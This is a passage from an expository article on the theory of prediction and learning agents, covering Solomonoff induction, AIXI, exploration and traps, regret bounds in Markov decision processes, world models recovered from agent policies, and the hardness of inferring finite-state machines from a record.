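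The true source may not be among the hypotheses. Hutter shows that if one hypothesis has an expected loss at most $c$ bits above that of the true source, the mixture's expected excess is at most $\log_2 N + c$ bits. This bound is useful if $c$ stays small. If the best hypothesis loses an extra 0.01 bits on every symbol, $c$ reaches 10,000 bits after a million symbols, and the 10 bits from $\log_2 N$ hardly matter.

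### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff applied the same idea to every source that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many such sources, so they can't all have the same positive weight, and Solomonoff gave more weight to simpler ones. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* shows that, even when the weights are unequal, the expected excess loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits if the true source has prior weight $w$.

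The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a binary string $x$ measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here, $U$ is a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million random bits have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of a random source, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A fair coin is therefore a very simple source, although a long record of its tosses is complex.

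Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines Solomonoff's mixture as

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$. This is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ if coin tosses supply its program. The programs themselves are deterministic, but Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out that we can rewrite the sum as a mixture over a much larger class that includes random sources.

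If a 100-bit program generates the entire sequence, the sum includes a term of at least $2^{-100}$ for every prefix of the sequence, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is at most 100 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to this loss, so the predictor makes at most 100 errors, even if the sequence is endless. The same argument applies to the binary digits of $\pi$, for example, with the length of the shortest program for $\pi$ in place of 100.

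For random sources, Solomonoff proved that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. In Hutter's version for binary observations,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\xi_U(0 \mid o_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid o_{<t})\right)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

up to an added constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the right side is about 34.7. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 3,470. The bound doesn't tell us when they will happen.

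Hutter also gives a bound for decisions such as whether to take an umbrella. Let each loss lie between 0 and 1. Let $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected total loss over $n$ steps of a predictor that knows the source and always minimizes its expected loss, and let $L_n^{\xi}$ be the same for a predictor that uses $\xi_U$. Then

$$0 \le L_n^{\xi} - L_n^{\mu} \le 2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}.$$

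Suppose the source has a complexity of 100 bits and the informed predictor expects to lose 1,000 units. The terms on the right are then about 138.6 and 526.6, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 665 units more. If the sequence continues until the informed predictor expects to lose 100,000 units, the limit on the excess rises to about 5,400 units, but it falls from about 67% of the unavoidable loss to about 5.4%.

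Hutter says that similar bounds "can hold for no active agent". Even for a passive agent, the bounds require the source to be computable, meaning some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Hutter considers this a very weak assumption because it holds for all valid physical theories.

The choice of the machine $U$ is a more practical difficulty. Changing it alters every complexity by at most a constant, but the constant could easily exceed 100 bits. Sunehag and Hutter use a box containing an apple, an orange or a carrot to show how a prior depends on the way we describe the possibilities. If the first binary digit distinguishes fruit from vegetables and the next distinguishes apples from oranges, the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit has 1/4. If each item has its own single-letter code, each has probability 1/3. Similarly, someone could build a machine on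 which a favourite hypothesis has a one-bit program. The evidence eventually outweighs such a choice, but the bounds for short sequences may be too loose to be useful.

No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string $x$. We can still use the bounds, because any program we can write for the source gives an upper limit on its complexity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method either. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output. The predictor is wrong every time, while Solomonoff's makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program can generate. So no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's on every computable sequence. The sequence is fixed in advance, so the failure doesn't depend on the predictor influencing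 its inputs.

### The passive case as a first step

Researchers often solve the passive problem first and then add actions. Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff's predictor from four principles about rational choice, then replace computable sequences with computable environments that respond to actions. The forum post *Stringological sequence prediction I* presents Kosoy's work on prediction as a step towards connecting the theory of agents with practical algorithms.

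*ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with a working program, beginning with "a passive agent which is unable to follow goals" or act on its environment. In one experiment, a learning module repeatedly processed a 434-frame video of a bird for 3,000 steps. It sorted the frames into 60 groups of similar images and learned which group tended to follow which. By the end, it predicted the next group perfectly.

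They then fed the module's predictions back to it as input, and it replayed the video from memory, faster than the original because it skipped small changes. The module was now active by the definition used here, because each output determined the next input, but it still had no goal.

To let the program pursue goals, Vítků and colleagues include its last action in its next observation. The predictor built for the passive case then learns to predict the program's own actions along with the rest of the observation. The program chooses the predicted state with the best expected reward and takes an action it has stored from that state.

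Paparo, Dunjko and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum speedup for active learning agents*, also start from a passive setting, but by this they mean an environment that waits for the agent to reply. The agent's actions may still affect what it sees next. They call two agents $A$ and $A'$ passively $\epsilon$-equal if, after every possible history $H_k$ of observations, actions and rewards, and for every new observation $s$,

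$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|P_A(a \mid H_k, s) - P_{A'}(a \mid H_k, s)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The left side is the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any set of actions. If it is always zero, the agents follow the same policy and perform equally well in every environment that waits. One recorded sequence can't show that it is always zero, because the agents might behave differently after a history the sequence doesn't contain.

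Small differences can also accumulate. Over $n$ steps, the probability of any set of histories can differ between the agents by up to $n\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the difference could reach 0.1 after 100 steps. If the agents are passive, they still receive observations with the same probabilities, and only the probabilities of their outputs can differ.

Paparo and colleagues compared a quantum agent with an ordinary one that makes nearly the same decisions. The quantum agent's internal steps grow roughly as the square root of the ordinary agent's, so 10,000 steps become 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This speedup makes no difference if the environment stays the same until the agent acts. But if the rewarded action changes before the slower agent can learn it, the faster agent can succeed where the slower one fails.

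The passive setting doesn't provide an absolute ranking of agents, either. Paparo and colleagues cite "no free lunch" theorems, according to which an agent that outperforms another in one environment must do worse than it in some other environment. This is compatible with Solomonoff's bounds because they depend on the complexity of the source. For a source about as complex as the data it has produced so far, the bounds guarantee almost nothing.

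### Computing cost and limited memory

The bound of $\log_2 N$ bits limits a predictor's excess loss but not the computation it needs. With $2^{100}$ hypotheses, the excess loss is at most 100 bits, but a program that evaluated each hypothesis separately, at a billion per second, would need about 40 trillion years to make one prediction.

Kosoy writes that few methods are at once efficient, backed by strong proven limits on their mistakes, and nearly perfect in the long run on a rich class of deterministic sequences. Solomonoff's predictor meets every requirement except efficiency. Some efficient methods for random sources come with proofs, but often the only deterministic sequences they learn to predict are periodic. Deep learning is very successful in practice but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes.

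Kosoy replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that are easier to work with. One measure in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) is the number of states of the smallest finite-state machine that can compute any symbol of the sequence from its position, written in a chosen base. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence begins 01101001. Counting positions from 0, its symbol is 0 if the position written in binary contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but a machine with two states can compute any of its symbols from the binary position.

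Kosoy gives efficient predictors for sequences that are simple by such measures and proves limits on their mistakes. The predictor in the third paper of the series needs very little memory on highly structured sequences, and the share of its predictions that are wrong falls towards zero. It is more efficient than an earlier predictor in the series but handles fewer kinds of sequence. Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

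The memory of Kosoy's predictors can grow as the sequence gets longer. A predictor with a fixed number of states can't predict the Thue–Morse sequence as well. As long as its guesses are right, each observation matches its guess, so its current state determines its next state. With $m$ states, it must return to an earlier state within $m$ steps and then repeat itself until it makes a mistake. But Axel Thue proved that this sequence never contains a block twice in a row followed by the block's first symbol. A run of $2m+1$ correct guesses would contain such a repetition, so every run of $2m+1$ guesses includes at least one error. A predictor with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states and therefore makes at least one error in every 2,049 guesses, however long it has been learning. Solomonoff's predictor eventually stops making errors on the same sequence.

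Too little memory can cause far more errors when the source is random. In the random source described earlier, each bit matches the one two steps before it with probability 0.9. A predictor that remembers the last two bits is wrong 10% of the time, but one that remembers only the last bit is wrong half the time, because that bit gives no information about the next. Vítků and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a module that has too few states to predict what comes next, and show that remembering one more step can solve it.

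A mixture over finite-state sources can learn to predict as well as the best of them. Hutter relates this kind of mixture to a fast prediction method that is related to the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. He notes that the mixture over all finite-state sources is not itself a finite-state source. A learner that can adapt to every finite-state source therefore needs memory that can grow without limit. Even when a small machine would predict a sequence well, finding it from a fixed record can be computationally hard.

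## What becomes harder when outputs affect inputs

The results about prediction assume that the observations would be the same whatever the predictor did. When outputs affect inputs, we have to separate three tasks that differ in difficulty. Describing a closed loop remains fairly easy when the policy and environment are both known. Choosing a policy for a known environment can require a great deal of computation, and learning to act well in an unknown environment can be impossible to guarantee. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the analysis of active settings "immensely more involved than the passive case".

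### Describing a loop and choosing a policy

To describe a known loop, we only have to run the two rules together. The probability of any history is a product:

$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots o_{t-1})\,\mu(o_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots o_{t-1} a_t).$$

If the agent has 10 internal states and the environment has 20, the loop has 200 joint states. Even if the agent and environment both behave randomly, a computer can work out how often each joint state occurs in the long run by solving about 200 linear equations.

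Choosing a policy is harder because there are so many possible policies. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and acts for ten steps. A deterministic policy must specify the first action, an action for each of the two possible first observations, an action for each of the four possible pairs of observations, and so on. That makes $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ situations with two possible actions in each, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies, or about $9 \times 10^{307}$.

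A passive predictor has just as many policies as an active agent. But if its loss at each step depends only on its current guess and the next symbol, it can choose the best guess in each of the 1,023 situations separately. An active agent can't choose its actions separately, because its first action may change which situations it meets later and what effects its actions have there.

If the environment is known, the agent can still avoid comparing whole policies by working backwards from the last step. Let $V(h)$ be the highest expected total of future rewards after the history $h$, and let $r(o)$ be the reward that comes with observation $o$. Then

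$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_o \mu(o \mid h a)\,[\,r(o) + V(hao)\,],$$

with $V = 0$ after the last step. For ten steps, this takes one comparison for each of 349,525 histories of actions and observations. Each extra step roughly quadruples the work, so thirty steps would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons.

Far less work is needed if the environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action. With 20 states and 30 steps, 600 comparisons are enough. Hutter sees nothing remarkable in defining the best policy for a known, deterministic environment, because assuming such an environment has "trivialized everything".

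### Beliefs about actions not taken

A learner in an unknown environment gets data only about the actions it takes. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the learner can pull one at each step. The learner knows that the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives nothing. The right lever either always gives a reward of 1 or never does, and the learner considers these equally likely.

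If the learner always pulls the left lever, each observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the weights stay at one half each. The learner predicts its observations as well as possible, but even after a million pulls it has learned nothing about the right lever.

The mixture's excess logarithmic loss is still at most $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ equally weighted environments, whatever actions the learner takes. In Hutter's version of the argument, the actions are "pure spectators". But the bound covers only predictions about what follows the actions the learner actually takes. To bound the reward the learner loses, we have to compare its rewards with those a different policy would have earned, and the learner may have no data about those.

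### The price of exploring

With only one pull left, the learner should choose the left lever, which has an expected reward of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the right. But if $n$ pulls remain, it can try the right lever once and keep pulling it only if it pays. The expected total is

$$\tfrac12 n + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6(n-1) = 0.8n - 0.3,$$

compared with $0.6n$ for always pulling left. Trying the right lever is better from two pulls onwards, and for ten pulls it gives 7.7 units instead of 6. The trial costs 0.1 units of expected reward at the first step, so a learner that maximizes only its next reward will never make it.

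Around 1960, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term *dual control* for the problem that a controller's actions have to both steer a system and reveal how it works. The best action for one purpose may be poor for the other, a conflict that a passive learner doesn't face.

In principle, a learner with a prior can turn the learning problem into a problem of choice. The mixture of its hypotheses is a fully specified environment, so the learner can find the best policy for the mixture by working backwards. That policy tries the right lever exactly when, according to the prior, the expected benefit of the trial outweighs the reward the learner expects to give up. Hutter notes that for levers that give rewards independently with unknown probabilities, there is an exact solution using *Gittins indices*, which score each lever based on what the learner has seen from it. In general,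 though, the calculation takes a great deal of computation, and its result is only as good as the prior.

Exploration can take a long time even if no mistake has lasting effects. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of many is correct and every other action gets a reward of 0. This is like a lock with 1,024 combinations that gives no hint of how close a guess is. The correct combination may come last, after 1,023 errors, whatever order someone tries them in. A passive predictor with 1,024 deterministic hypotheses makes at most ten errors, because each error eliminates at least half the remaining weight, whereas a wrong guess at the lock rules out only one combination. Specifying the combination takes 10 bits, so a bound on the number of errors that depends only on the environment's complexity $K$ has to grow like $2^K$ rather than $K$.

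### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Now suppose the first pull is final. One lever gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Hutter calls this example "HeavenHell".

If a policy pulls the left lever with probability $q$, its expected average reward is $q$ if the left lever is the good one and $1-q$ if the right lever is. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. The highest expected average a policy can guarantee is therefore 1/2, which a coin toss achieves. Someone who knew which lever was good would get 1 at every step, so over $n$ steps every policy has an expected regret of at least $n/2$ in one of the two environments.

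The bad lever leads to a *trap*, a situation from which no later action can restore what was lost. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows at least in proportion to time. A learner that explores at random will probably fall into one eventually. For example, one of two actions might always lead to a trap, and the learner might pick an action at random on 1% of its steps. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other steps, its chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps is below 1%.

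By contrast, a passive learner that knows a sequence is either all 0s or all 1s makes at most one error, however long the sequence is, because it sees the first symbol after guessing it. Both learners start with two hypotheses and need only one observation to identify the true one. If both start with equal weights on their hypotheses, each has a total logarithmic loss of 1 bit. But the lever puller may lose every later reward because of its first choice.

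Hutter concludes that no agent can have a general guarantee like the one for passive agents. Whatever an agent does first, one of the two environments may give it low reward forever, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. This doesn't rule out a guarantee for a more limited class of environments.

Hutter also considered counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, and requiring their share to fall to zero. By that measure, pulling the bad lever is a single error, which he considers fairer to a learner that couldn't have known better. But once the learner is in the trap, all actions are equally good and none counts as wrong, so an agent could get an almost perfect record by ruining its prospects at the first step.

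### Pareto optimality and bad priors

Hutter's *AIXI* is an idealized agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor to environments that respond to actions. It weights programs by their length in the same way, but each program $q$ now reads the agent's actions and returns observations:

$$\xi(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t}) = o_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

AIXI then works backwards from a final step, as described above, but uses this universal mixture in place of the known environment $\mu$. After each history, it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, because it covers every possible program.

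Since AIXI couldn't have a bound like the passive one, Hutter proved a weaker property, *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved the same property for Bayesian mixtures in passive prediction, but those mixtures also have bounds on their excess loss.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which makes Pareto optimality trivial there. Suppose that policy B does at least as well as policy A everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history. We can construct an environment that produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's action and 0 forever to any other. A does better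 than B there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

So "always pull the left lever" and "always do nothing" are both Pareto optimal. The proof uses an environment with a trap that punishes every departure from policy A, however foolish A is. This environment needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds when the class is restricted to finite environments.

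Leike and Hutter used a similar trap to construct a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy we like. Let $\xi$ be the original universal mixture and $\pi$ any computable policy. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

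where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give every observation the same probability, so their relative weights never change. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ always has 10/11 of the total weight. If we measure future rewards as an average between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore never departs while it expects more than 0.1 from following $\pi$.

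The same change of prior would do little harm to a passive predictor. The new mixture gives every sequence at least $\varepsilon/2 = 1/20$ of its original probability, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss rises by at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. A passive predictor keeps receiving evidence that can correct its prior, but AIXI would have to deviate from $\pi$ to get the evidence it needs.

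Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also averages 1/3, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. The prior has this effect only on an agent that values later rewards. If AIXI considered just the next reward, it would predict well.

They also constructed an *indifference prior* for an agent that will live for a fixed number of steps. This prior scrambles the possible effects of actions so thoroughly that, according to the mixture, the agent's lifetime observations don't depend on its actions. The agent therefore treats itself as passive, even if it isn't. Every policy looks equally good to it, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior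 that prevents a version of AIXI with limited computing time from taking any action.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule out these priors on the grounds that they are too strange for anyone to choose. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. Requiring short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine would limit the bias, but the same problem would then arise in choosing the reference machine.

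### Agents that stop exploring

Even without a specially chosen prior, AIXI may fail to learn how to act well. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau, in papers from 2010 and 2013, disproved a conjecture of Hutter's by showing that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, even in the long run. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the main idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

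To see why stopping is a problem, suppose that the left lever gives an average reward of 0.6 and the right lever has given nothing each time the agent tried it. The agent eventually decides that another try isn't worthwhile and pulls the left lever from then on. A second environment is identical until the agent's last try of the right lever, but from the next day onwards that lever gives 1 at every pull. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves identically and averages 0.6 per pull forever when it could have had 1. The second environment is also computable, since its program needs only the date of the change.

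*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* distinguishes two goals for an agent in an unknown environment. A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent gets ever closer to the best policy, whereas a *weakly asymptotically optimal* agent does so only on average, so it can keep making occasional detours to explore. The paper proves that some agents achieve the weak goal for certain ways of valuing future rewards, but that no computable agent can, and that no agent achieves the strong goal for any reasonable way of valuing them.

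That last proof covers agents that choose their actions deterministically. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that explores at random and achieves the strong goal in all computable environments, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq isn't computable in general.

Both goals compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation onwards, not with what it could have achieved from the start. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and gets no reward afterwards is therefore asymptotically optimal, as the paper on Inq acknowledges. Leike and Hutter raise a similar objection to BayesExp, an agent that adds extra exploration to a Bayesian policy. It achieves the weak goal only by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. An agent in an environment that may contain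 traps risks ruin if it tries everything, but it may miss something better if it stops exploring.

A second learner in the environment creates another difficulty. The passive bounds require the true source to be among the predictor's hypotheses, or at least close to one of them. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment containing another AIXI is not among them. Hutter calls this the "grain of truth" problem and considers it the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems.

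### Conditions that restore guarantees

Learning is much easier to guarantee if the agent can always get back to any state. A Markov decision process with this property is called *communicating*. Its *diameter* $D$ measures how long the return can take. For each pair of states, we take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and $D$ is the largest of these averages.

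*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a regret bound for such environments. Its algorithm, UCRL2, records how often each action has led to each state. It assumes it is in whichever environment allows the highest reward among those that fit this data reasonably well, and follows the best policy for that environment. If the assumption is too optimistic, the agent visits the states it was wrong about and collects the data it needs to correct the error.

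*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the bound with its constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\eta)}.$$

On the left, $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward of any policy, so the difference is the algorithm's regret after $T$ steps. On the right, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions per state, and $\eta$ is the chance that the bound fails. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that the algorithm doesn't need to know $D$.

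For example, suppose there are two rooms with unknown rewards, and the agent can either stay or try to move, with each attempt to move succeeding half the time. Then $S = A = 2$, and $D = 2$ because moving takes two steps on average. With $\eta = 0.05$, the bound allows an average regret of 0.79 per step after a million steps and 0.089 after a hundred million. The bound is very loose for such a simple environment, but the average regret does fall towards zero. In the HeavenHell example, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

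Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reports an algorithm whose regret matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. More recent work, such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), still assumes that every state stays reachable.

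It can also be hard to learn whether a state is reachable. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), one policy earns 1/2 per step on average. Another action leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a better state, where the agent can earn 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, trying this action wastes time, but however many times it fails, the agent can't rule out that $\varepsilon$ is positive but very small. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, an efficient learner can't achieve logarithmic regret if some states are unreachable, although it can in communicating environments.

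Resets also keep mistakes from being permanent, provided the agent retains its memory. If the HeavenHell machine resets after every ten pulls, with the same lever good each time, the learner can lose at most the first ten rewards, so it gets at least 990 units over 1,000 pulls. Researchers often rely on such resets when they train a program in a simulator, but resets don't help if one mistake prevents the next reset.

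An advisor can help when the agent has neither resets nor a way back. In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can let an advisor choose some of its actions. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a finite set of possible Markov decision processes with finitely many states, even if they contain traps. On the HeavenHell machine, the agent would ask the advisor to make the first pull. The guarantee replaces an assumption about the environment with one about the advisor, because an advisor who knows no more than the agent would choose no better than a coin toss.

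A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in each of them. Hutter's more general condition is that some self-optimizing policy exists for the class. The Bayesian policy built from a mixture over that class is then self-optimizing too. Classes that meet this condition include levers with fixed but unknown probabilities, repeated games, and Markov decision processes in which the agent can keep returning to every state. The class of all computable environments does not meet it, because that class contains HeavenHell.

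### What a capable agent's policy reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, we can reconstruct the probabilities of its environment from its policy. This result counts against the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour could come from interaction alone.

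In this setting, an agent observes the complete state of a finite, communicating environment whose transition probabilities don't change. It receives a goal, such as reaching a series of states in a given order. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in the series. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

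Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number by studying the agent. We can give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then press the button 100 times and see the lamp light at most $k$ times.
- Turn right first, then press the button 100 times and see the lamp light more than $k$ times.

The agent has to commit with its first move. If $k$ is 50, it should turn right, because the lamp will almost certainly light more than 50 times. If $k$ is 90, it should turn left. We can find where its choice switches by asking about every $k$ from 0 to 100. For a perfect agent, the switch is at about 70, so we can estimate the probability as 0.7 without watching the agent press the button.

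An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, because the two options are almost equally good near the switching point. For an agent competent up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices. A goal with 100 presses has depth 201, since each press adds two subgoals and the first move adds one. With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.048. With 10,000 presses, it is at most 0.0048.

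They also prove that this doesn't work for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent may need to know which of two buttons is more likely to light the lamp, but it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its policy therefore doesn't determine the probabilities.

In experiments, Richens and colleagues trained agents on data from a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth $n$.

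The result shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The theorem also assumes an agent that is already competent, so it doesn't show how an agent could become competent in an unknown environment. It assumes that every state stays reachable too, so it doesn't cover environments with traps.

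The original theorem requires a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. The estimate is somewhat less precise. With 100 presses, $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error rises from 0.048 to about 0.074. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to be so versatile. A huge number of sequences satisfy the goal "at most $k$ lights in 100 presses", but goals that only two sequences satisfy are enough.

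In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of goals. The bound on the average error then has one part that shrinks as the goals get deeper and another that depends on the agent's average shortfall. If the shortfall stays the same, the bound never falls to zero, however deep the goals are.

Nayebi shows that even a perfect reconstruction gives the probability of each result if we set the action by hand, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two machines each have two buttons, and each button lights a lamp half the time. In the first machine, a coin toss decides whether both buttons work or neither does. In the second, the toss decides which one works. An agent that presses one button per toss gets the same results from both machines, so we can't tell from its policy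 which machine it is using. But if it presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have worked in the first machine and would have failed in the second.

If the agent sees only part of the environment's state, different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations, so its policy need not reveal the mechanism. Nayebi proves that the agent still needs a suitable memory. Suppose the lamp will probably light after one history and probably won't after another. An agent that bets well after both must be in a different internal state after each, even if its latest observation is the same. It doesn't need to distinguish two histories if no goal depends on the difference.

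## When acting makes learning easier

A system that influences its own inputs is harder to analyse than a passive one, but it may learn about its environment more easily. It can often bring about an informative observation that a passive system would have to wait for.

A learner might try to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 by finding out whether it lies above or below various points. A learner that chooses the points can start at 0.5, then try 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the number, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024. If the points are random instead, most answers add nothing to the earlier ones, and after 1,000 points the interval is still about 2/1,000 wide on average. The first learner is active because it chooses where to look, as in function minimisation.

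Choosing the questions doesn't always help this much. If the answer is "yes" only inside a hidden stretch 1/1,000 long, a "no" rules out very little. The learner may need about 1,000 questions to get its first "yes", which is hardly better than it would do with random points. After that, it can find the edges to within a millionth with about ten more questions.

Halving is also fragile, because one wrong answer sends the learner into the wrong half for good. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time. Asking each question seven times and going with the majority raises this to 97%, but takes 70 questions. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, so it does nothing if the same question always gets the same wrong answer.

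### Finding a machine from a fixed record

Choosing the inputs can help much more when the hidden object is a finite-state machine. The passive investigator has only a log of the machine's past inputs and outputs, while the active one can choose new inputs.

A machine with a separate state for every recorded step always fits the log, but it can't be used to predict what happens on inputs outside the log. The usual task is therefore to find the smallest machine that fits. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin both showed in 1978 that this task is *NP-hard* (recounted in Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, 2026). No known method solves every NP-hard problem of this kind in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt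 that one exists.

Dumitru and colleagues review a proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. It concerns graph colouring, and exam timetabling is an everyday example. A school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. A hypothetical machine takes as inputs the names of exams and of clashes, which are pairs of exams that share a student. The machine shows "yes" at the start and "no" after the name of any exam. If the next input is a clash that involves this exam, the machine shows "yes" if the exam is alphabetically first of the pair and "no" if it is second. The log contains these outputs for every exam and each of its clashes.

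If history and physics clash, the same second input gives "yes" after history and "no" after physics. The two exams must therefore lead to different states, while exams that don't clash can share one. Each state that follows an exam represents a time slot, so a machine with four states, one for the start and three for the slots, fits the log if and only if three slots are enough. A fast method for finding the smallest machine would therefore also solve every timetabling problem of this kind quickly, and those problems are known to be hard.

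Dumitru and colleagues prove that the task stays hard even if the log is a single unbroken recording with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. They join separate tests into one recording by placing long runs of 0s between the tests. Each run forces any sufficiently small machine back to the same state before the next test. The result also holds for Mealy machines.

Accepting a somewhat larger machine doesn't remove the difficulty in general. If the smallest machine has $m$ states, then for any fixed power $c$, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a machine with at most $m^c$ states, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved in polynomial time. Whether this also holds for a single recording is still open.

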